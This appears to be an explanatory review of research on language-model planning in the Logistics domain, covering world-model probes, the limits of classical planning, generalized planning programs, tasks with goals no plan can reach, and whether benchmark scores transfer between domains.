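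In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026) found a little transfer to Logistics on a much easier task, predicting the state that follows an action rather than writing a plan. A language model turns descriptions of a state and an action into lists of numbers, and a small trained network then predicts the numbers for the next state. The system ranks 128 candidate states by how well they match the prediction and succeeds if the correct one is in the top five, so guessing would succeed 3.9% of the time.

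After training only on Ferry, in which a boat carries one car at a time, the system succeeded on 22.3% of Logistics questions. This was by far the best result among 72 pairs of domains, which averaged 6.6%. When trained on Logistics instead, the system succeeded on only 7.7% of Ferry questions. Shlomi and colleagues attribute the Ferry-to-Logistics result to similar descriptions, since both domains involve moving objects between locations.

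This is weak evidence that the network learned how transport works. One action changes little, so the next state closely resembles the current one. The transfer test drew its wrong candidates from the whole domain. With candidates drawn that way, predicting that nothing would change succeeded 73.7% of the time on average across Ferry, Logistics and Goldminer, a mining domain. The network trained on Ferry beat random guessing but probably did far worse than this trivial rule.

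The system also struggled with new Logistics problems after training on other Logistics problems. It succeeded on 53.7% of questions, compared with 49.8% for predicting no change. A conventional program succeeded on every question after inferring each action's add and delete lists from the same examples, with every state given as a list of facts. So the examples contained enough information to recover the rules, but the network didn't learn them.

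### Three ways to make training plans

These tests measure only what trained models can do. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) looked inside trained models for a world model, an internal record of which facts are true and which actions are possible. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, on Blocksworld and on a simplified Logistics world.

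In the simplified world, one airplane carries three or four packages among four locations, two in each of two cities. There are no trucks or airports. The airplane can be in any of four places and each package in any of five (the four locations or the airplane), so there are 4 × 5³ = 500 states with three packages and 4 × 5⁴ = 2,500 with four.

Emami and colleagues compared three kinds of training plan:

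- **Planner plans.** Fast Downward solves randomly generated problems. Emami and colleagues call its plans optimal.
- **Random walks.** A program starts in some state and takes two to five legal actions at random. Wherever it ends up becomes the goal, and the actions become the plan.
- **Random walks without repeats.** The program does the same but never returns to a state it has already visited.

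An ordinary random walk might load a package onto a plane, unload it and then fly the plane away. Such a plan is legal but wasteful, and it reaches its goal only because the program chose the goal afterward.

For Logistics, each training set had about 16,200 plans. All three kinds of training produced models that solved at least 99% of 166 new problems. However, each of these problems combined a familiar goal with a starting state that the model hadn't seen with that goal. In the planner data, a goal gives a location for every package, so there are only 4³ + 4⁴ = 320 possible goals, and each appears in about 50 training plans on average. The model can't have memorized every answer, since there are almost 280,000 combinations of goal and starting state, but it wasn't tested on a new kind of problem either.

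### Why the probes and the ranking disagree

Emami and colleagues then tested whether each model distinguished legal actions from impossible ones. They stopped a plan at a random step, listed every action that someone could write down next, and examined the model's response to each in two ways.

The ranking test scores each action by the average log-probability the model assigns to its tokens. The model passes the test for a given plan only if every legal action scores higher than every impossible one.

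The other method uses linear probes. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Emami and colleagues trained probes on examples labeled legal or impossible and tested them on other examples. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the answer in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

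| Training plans | Problems solved | Ranking test passed | Probe score for legality |
|---|---|---|---|
| planner plans | 99% | 4% | close to 1 |
| random walks | 100% | 82% | close to 1 |
| random walks without repeats | 100% | 33% | close to 1 |

The probe score is F1, which combines the share of legal actions the probe finds with the share of its "legal" labels that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The model trained on planner plans barely distinguished possible from impossible actions when measured by the ranking test, but did so almost perfectly when measured by the probes.

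Suppose, for example, that the airplane is at l0-0 with p1 aboard, p0 is at l0-0, and p2 is at l1-0. The only thing left to do is unload p1. The five legal actions are unloading p1, loading p0, and flying to any of the other three locations. Another 31 actions are impossible, not counting flights from a place to itself.

| Possible next action | Legal | Appears in planner plans here | Appears in random walks here |
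|---|---|---|---|
| unload p1 at l0-0 | yes | yes | yes |
| load p0 at l0-0 | yes | no | sometimes |
| fly to l1-1 | yes | no | sometimes |
| unload p1 at l1-0 | no | no | no |
| load p2 at l0-0 | no | no | no |

Fine-tuning pushes the model's probabilities toward how often each action comes next in the training plans. In plans produced by a planner, loading p0 never comes next here because it is useless, and loading p2 never does because it is impossible, so training doesn't teach the model to rank one above the other. In random walks, every legal action has some chance of coming next and impossible actions have none, so a model that imitates them well will pass the ranking test.

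The scoring method can rank an impossible action above a legal one. The impossible action "unload p1 at l1-0" matches the expected action until its last word. Suppose, for illustration, that each action has ten tokens and this one contains a single surprising token with a log-probability of −8, so its average is −0.8. If the legal action "load p0 at l0-0" has one surprising token at −12, its average is −1.2 and it ranks lower. A single reversal like this is enough to fail the test for that plan.

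The lower score for random walks without repeats has a similar cause. In this world, the next action can always undo the last one, by unloading a package just loaded or flying back. Undoing an action is legal, so a model has to give it a high score to do well on the ranking test. But undoing an action returns to a state already visited, so it never occurs in these training plans. Emami and colleagues also suggest that the ban on repeats explains the gap.

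The probes avoid this problem because they are trained on their own labels. They test whether the activations contain information about legality, while the ranking test shows whether the model's probabilities reflect it. Training a model to write efficient plans encourages it to give useless actions almost no probability, whether or not they are legal. Its 4% score is therefore not evidence that it hasn't learned the rules, and the 82% score after random-walk training doesn't show that the model has learned them better. The ranking test is also very strict. A random order of the 36 actions in the example would pass about once in 377,000 tries.

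Training the models to write out each state, as Verma and colleagues did, hardly changed the ranking results in Logistics. The scores were 4% for planner plans, 79% for random walks and 27% for walks without repeats. It made planning less reliable at first. The two random-walk models reached the goal in 5% and 2% of problems, although most of their plans were still legal. Training on more plans largely fixed this.

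### What the probes leave open

Emami and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on valid plans enables a model to encode whether an action is legal. The probes show that this information is present after fine-tuning, but not that fine-tuning produced it, because the comparison includes only fine-tuned models. The original Gemma model may already have encoded legality when it processed the problem and the proposed action. Running the same probes on it would show how much fine-tuning added.

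It is also unclear whether the models use this information, since activations can contain information that has no effect on what a model writes next. A direct test would be to change the activations so that the probe classifies a legal action as impossible, then see whether the model avoids that action. Emami and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't establish such a causal link.

Probes for single facts gave mixed results. In the random-walk models, the probes were least accurate at identifying which package was at which location, and Emami and colleagues conclude that the models had only partly recovered the world. But a model that can determine whether p0 can be loaded at l0-0 must have some information about whether p0 is there. The probes read the activations at the words of the proposed action, and determining whether p0 can be loaded doesn't require the location of p2. The missing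 facts may be encoded at other words in the text.

The F1 score also makes rare facts look harder for a probe to detect, a possibility that Emami and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a probe recognizes a fact in 90% of the cases where it is true and wrongly reports it in 10% of the cases where it is false. With these error rates, F1 is 0.90 if the fact is true half the time, but 0.78 if it is true a fifth of the time, as it would be for a package equally likely to be in any of its five positions.

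If passing the ranking test indicates a better world model, models that pass should do better on larger problems. Emami and colleagues checked this only in Blocksworld, where they trained models on problems with three to five blocks and tested them on PlanBench problems with six to ten.

| Training plans | Ranking test, 3–5 blocks | Solved, 6 blocks | Solved, 8 blocks | Solved, 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
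| planner plans | 9% | 59% | 14% | 6% |
| random walks | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| random walks without repeats | 36% | 53% | 6% | 0% |

The models with the best ranking scores solved none of the larger problems. With six blocks, 72% of their plans were legal throughout, but none reached the goal. Their training plans had at most five steps and often included pointless moves, so the models had little chance to learn to work toward a goal many steps away. The difference between the other two rows is small compared with the variation between training runs.

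The legality probes still did well on the larger problems, including for the models that solved none of them. So a model can fail to produce a plan even when information about which actions are possible is easy to read from its activations. This fits with Kokel and colleagues' finding that training a model on single-step questions hardly improved its Logistics plans.

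## What the Logistics world leaves out of planning

A model that solved every Logistics problem would still have handled only part of what planning involves. Real deliveries face full trucks, late flights and missing parcels, none of which can occur in Logistics. Some of the gaps are common to all classical planning, while others are specific to Logistics.

### Features that the rules exclude

*Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2025) lists the simplifying assumptions of classical planning and the kinds of planning that result from dropping them. The table applies part of that list to deliveries.

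| Missing feature | What it could look like in a delivery | Research area |
|---|---|---|
| capacity | a truck can carry only two packages | numeric planning |
| deadlines | a package has to arrive by noon | temporal planning |
| uncertain results | a truck sometimes breaks down | probabilistic planning |
| hidden facts | a package is at one of two addresses | conformant planning |
| conflicting goals | there is enough fuel for only some deliveries | oversubscription planning |
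| unknown rules | nobody has said which airports accept which airplanes | learning a planning model |

Adding a feature doesn't always make valid plans harder to find. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) includes a loading action with a capacity limit. The vehicle's remaining capacity must be at least the package's weight, and loading reduces the capacity by that weight. A planner that delivers one package at a time could ignore this limit unless any package was too heavy for the vehicle.

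Deadlines are harder to ignore because they can rule out delivering packages one at a time. Suppose a truck parked at the airport has to bring back two packages from the same house. With PlanBench's action times (one minute to load or unload, two to drive), separate deliveries take 12 minutes and a shared trip takes 8, so a ten-minute deadline would require the shared trip.

If a package may be at either of two addresses, a fixed list of Logistics actions can't guarantee delivery, because loading is impossible at the wrong one. The planner has to check where the package is before loading it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested something close to this by letting four older models act one step at a time and inspect the state at any point. An impossible action ended the attempt. The models could also write a whole plan first and then carry it out, but the best success rate was 40%, compared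 with 78% for the best method of writing the plan all at once. The models checked the current state before only 7% of their actions.

PlanBench's prompts also supply the rules, which in practice somebody has to work out. Katz and colleagues note that writing an accurate description of a task is often the bottleneck in using a planner.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

Every Logistics action is reversible. A truck can drive back, an airplane can fly back, and unloading reverses loading. A planner can therefore undo any series of legal actions, so a problem that was solvable at the start remains solvable.

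In the two-city problem from the first section, package p0 has to stay at l0-1. Suppose truck t0 takes it to the airport, l0-0, by mistake. Three more actions repair the error: load p0, drive to l0-1 and unload it. The plan is longer than necessary but still valid.

Sokoban is different. A player walks around a grid and has to push boxes onto marked squares. The player can push a box but can't pull it. In this small example, `#` is a wall, `$` the box, `@` the player and `.` the goal:

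```
######
# $@.#
#    #
######
```

Stepping left is a legal move, but it pushes the box into the corner for good and makes the problem unsolvable. The player would have to stand to the left of the box to push it right, or above it to push it down, and there are walls in both places. The correct plan goes around the box first: down, left, left, up, right, right.

Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 55 Sokoban problems with one to four boxes. It solved 7 of them, or 12.7%, compared with 94% of the Logistics problems. Unlike Logistics, Sokoban has moves that can't be undone, and it also requires tracking positions on a grid. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in Sokoban but takes polynomial time in Logistics.

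A domain can be easy for language models even when it allows irreversible mistakes. In Spanner, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, collecting spanners to tighten the nuts there (Stein, Jain and colleagues, *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, 2026). Each spanner works only once, and he can't go back for one he has left behind, but he can avoid running short by picking up every spanner he passes. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner problems but only 15 of 45 in Sokoban, where no such simple rule prevents boxes from getting stuck.

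### SokoBench and the 25-move limit

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduces Sokoban to a corridor one square wide. The player starts at one end, the goal is at the other, and one box is between them. The only solution is to keep walking in the same direction, so the answer is one letter repeated the right number of times. The corridors have 20 lengths, from 5 to 100 squares, and four orientations.

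The team tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy fell once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and the models almost always failed on the longest corridors. The January 2026 preprint suggested "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity." In the published version, Monti and colleagues instead attribute the decline to errors that accumulate when a model writes its answer in one pass.

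The later explanation fits the test better, because the corridor has no dead ends or real choices. Monti and colleagues think the models mainly lost count. By the per-step formula from the section on scores, a 2% chance of miscounting at each square would give an accuracy of 60% for 25 squares, 36% for 50 and 13% for 100. The formula doesn't explain why GPT-5-mini did unusually well at around 50 squares.

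Another experiment supports the counting explanation. When GPT-5-mini wrote the problem in PDDL and a conventional planner solved it, the results improved only modestly. Syntax errors were rare. In many failures, the planner returned a plan that went in the right direction but stopped too soon, evidently because the model had described the wrong corridor.

The 25-move figure is therefore not a general limit on planning, and Monti and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to richer domains. In the sliding-puzzle tests described earlier, the three best models, all newer, gave valid solutions to every board, including those that needed 60 moves.

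### One program for every Logistics problem

The method of delivering one package at a time is simple enough to write as a short program:

```
for each package p with a destination g:
    if p and g are in different cities:
        take p by truck to the airport of its city
        take p by airplane to the airport of g's city
    take p by truck to g
```

To "take" a package means to bring the vehicle to it, load it, move the vehicle and unload it, skipping any unnecessary step. The program never compares alternative plans. Planning researchers call such a program a generalized plan because it works for a whole domain instead of a single problem.

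Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, had language models write such programs in Python for 17 domains, including Logistics. A model first wrote its strategy in pseudocode and tried to follow it on a few small problems. The validator VAL checked the resulting plans, and the model used the error reports to find and correct faults in the strategy. The model then turned the strategy into a program and debugged it similarly.

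In one Logistics run, the first strategy left out unloading a package from the truck before loading it onto the airplane. After VAL rejected the resulting plan, the model found the missing step and added it.

GPT-4o's programs solved all of the Logistics test problems in each of three runs, while the programs it wrote with an earlier method solved 2% on average. When GPT-4o wrote each plan directly, it solved only 10% of PlanBench's Logistics problems, a different set of problems. The team read the programs with perfect scores and concluded that they would solve every problem the generators could produce, at any size.

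That guarantee depends on what the generators leave out. A standard Logistics goal never mentions a vehicle, for example. If the goals also required truck t0 to finish at l0-1, a program that handled them one by one might park the truck there and then drive it away for the next delivery.

Chen and colleagues had models write programs for ten other domains, including Transport and Sokoban. The programs choose one action at a time from a list of legal ones, and the system replaces any impossible choice with a random legal action. Any plan the system returns is therefore valid, but the program may never reach the goal. In Logistics, a random legal action could only waste steps, but in Sokoban it might push a box into a corner and leave it stuck there.

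Stein and colleagues, whose 2026 work describes Spanner, replaced the reading by hand with computer-checked proofs. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write a program and a proof that it solves every problem meeting stated conditions, such as all nuts being at the gate. The model succeeded in 12 of 13 domains. Earlier automatic methods had managed such proofs only in simple cases, such as Logistics with a single vehicle. People still had to write the conditions, so each proof covers only problems that meet them.

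### Search or a known routine?

A model that passes the Logistics test may have searched for its plans or may have carried out a routine like the program above. Katz and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about planning in general from domains that a program can solve without search. They give Blocksworld as another example, where a program can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often used this method in its written reasoning.

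Carrying out a routine still takes skill. The model has to recognize that the routine fits the rules, apply it to new objects and keep track of every vehicle, possibly over hundreds of steps. Many earlier models couldn't do this, even though descriptions of Logistics were easy to find online. A dispatcher who follows the same procedure for every parcel is also competent, and searching for a new method each time would waste effort in this domain.

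The source of the routine also matters. In the 2025 experiments, Stein and colleagues gave seven domains new but meaningful names. For example, the ferry that carries cars became a squirrel that carries nuts from tree to tree. GPT-4o's programs solved 76% of the problems on average, the same as with the original names. With meaningless labels such as "action_1", the average fell to 35%. The model evidently didn't need to have seen the exact domain before, but it relied on names that made sense. Scores for individual domains rose or fell sharply, which the averages don't show, and each result comes from only three runs.

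### Goals that no plan can reach

Standard Logistics generators produce only solvable problems, so a model can do well without checking whether a plan exists. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made some problems impossible by removing the only truck from a package's destination city, so the package can reach the airport there but can't go any farther.

A model can correctly answer "impossible" by guessing, because the answer is a single word. A fair test must also include solvable problems and count how often the model wrongly calls them impossible. A planner or a proof has to establish that a problem is impossible, because VAL can only check a plan.

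In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues added a contradictory condition to the goals of 100 Blocksworld problems. o1-preview correctly labeled 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. The other 19 answers were the empty plans discussed in the section on grading. When random strings replaced the names, o1-preview correctly labeled 16% as impossible.

Later results vary widely. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on solvable and impossible versions of puzzles and competition mathematics problems. They made mazes impossible by placing an obstacle where every route had to pass. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) made tasks for AI agents impossible in four ways, including by removing a required tool.

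| Impossible task | Model | Recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld with a contradictory goal | o1-preview | 27% |
| five planning domains, including Logistics | four older models | 9% |
| hard mazes with every route blocked | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 94% |
| | Gemini 3 | 91% |
| competition mathematics with a contradiction | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 43% |
| | Gemini 3 | 21% |
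| agent tasks with a required tool removed | GPT-5 | 75% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 65% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% |

The 9% comes from Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, who chose models without extended reasoning. Those models called a solvable task impossible in only 1 of 1,440 attempts. When writing whole plans, they correctly recognized a task as impossible 22 times, but 13 of those were on a single problem, in which a robot could never pick up a ball.

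A model that can solve a kind of problem may still fail to notice when one is impossible. Gemini 3 solved 95% of the solvable mathematics problems but recognized only 21% of the contradictory ones. The mazes were much easier to judge, perhaps because a model can trace every route until it reaches the obstacle. A Logistics problem with a missing truck resembles a blocked maze in this respect, so the best current models might well recognize that it is impossible. However, none of these studies gave such a problem to a reasoning model.

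Training can improve a model's ability to recognize impossible problems. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a mixture of solvable and impossible problems, with a penalty for calling a solvable problem impossible. Its recognition rate rose from 39% to 88%, and its accuracy on solvable problems rose from 43% to 69%. When they used the penalty without impossible problems, the model stopped refusing altogether.

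### Does a Logistics score predict other scores?

The results of Corrêa and colleagues suggest that a model's score in one domain is a much better guide to how it will rank against other models in other domains than to the share of problems it will solve there.

The seven models rank in the same order on Transport as on the other seven domains combined, apart from two ties. This is partly because the models differ so widely in ability, from GPT-3.5, which solved nothing, to Gemini 3.1 Pro, that a test of almost any difficult skill might rank them similarly.

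The number of problems solved varies much more from domain to domain (see the section on scores). Each domain in the table has 45 problems, and the last column gives the highest score among three conventional planners.

| Domain | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 45 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | 27 | 30 | 33 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 15 | 22 |
| Rovers | 14 | 16 | 34 |

Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in agent tasks. The models that were best at planning a whole task also tended to be best at choosing the next step, which they did much more successfully.

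Tests of everyday "planning" may measure something different, because many trip and calendar tasks are closer to scheduling. Valmeekam and colleagues distinguish scheduling, which mainly assigns limited resources such as time slots, from planning, where the order of actions determines what is possible next. Scheduling generally has lower computational complexity, yet o1-preview solved only 10% of 180 travel-planning problems and 4% of 200 trips with ten cities.

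Scheduling also involves more than one skill. The smaller o1-mini solved 94% of calendar problems but only 1% of the ten-city trips. Some of the trip failures may reflect disputed conventions for counting travel days, but these can hardly explain such a large gap. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* likewise reports that models do well on standard planning tasks but fail on problems that are mainly about satisfying constraints.

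Stanford's AIMS Lab has released individual results for PlanBench, the benchmark by Valmeekam and colleagues. They cover 11,076 items and 42 test subjects, with each recorded answer marked correct or incorrect. A researcher could use these results to check whether models that solve long Logistics problems also solve long Blocksworld problems.

The estimate would be rough, however. With 42 independent subjects, a measured correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.23 to 0.70. Models from the same company aren't fully independent, so the uncertainty would be larger. PlanBench results alone can't show whether a Logistics score predicts success at booking trips or running a warehouse.

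### Many domains or one revealing failure

Katz and colleagues argue that research on language-model planning should adopt the standards of the older planning field. They recommend testing on many domains, because a result from one may reflect that domain's peculiarities. If a system can't guarantee that its plans are valid, they want its answers checked by a sound validator, which never accepts an invalid plan. They also recommend comparing the system with conventional planners built for the same kind of task.

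In the previous table, Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally badly on Sokoban and Rovers. The best planner solved 34 of the 45 Rovers problems but fewer than half of the Sokoban problems, which were hard for every system tested. Gemini's low Rovers score is therefore better evidence of a weakness specific to the model than its low Sokoban score.

How often a language model finds the shortest plan can show how well it combines deliveries, even though it can't guarantee finding one. Katz and colleagues go too far in calling this measure meaningless for planners without that guarantee. Their objection makes sense in a competition between planners that guarantee optimal plans.

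Testing a variety of domains matters less when a model fails an easy test. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues described their Blocksworld problems, which had at most five blocks, as "somewhat simple". GPT-3 and InstructGPT-3 couldn't solve any of the five-block problems. These failures were enough to show that the models weren't reliable general planners, without tests in other domains.

Suppose a general planner has a 99% chance of passing a Logistics test, while a model that knows only the delivery routine has a 60% chance. If the two kinds of model are equally likely beforehand, a failure lowers the probability that the model is a general planner from 50% to about 2%, but a pass raises it only to 62%. These numbers are invented and assume that the test works properly. If a strict parser or a short output limit made one general planner in five fail, a model that failed would still have a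 33% chance of being a general planner.
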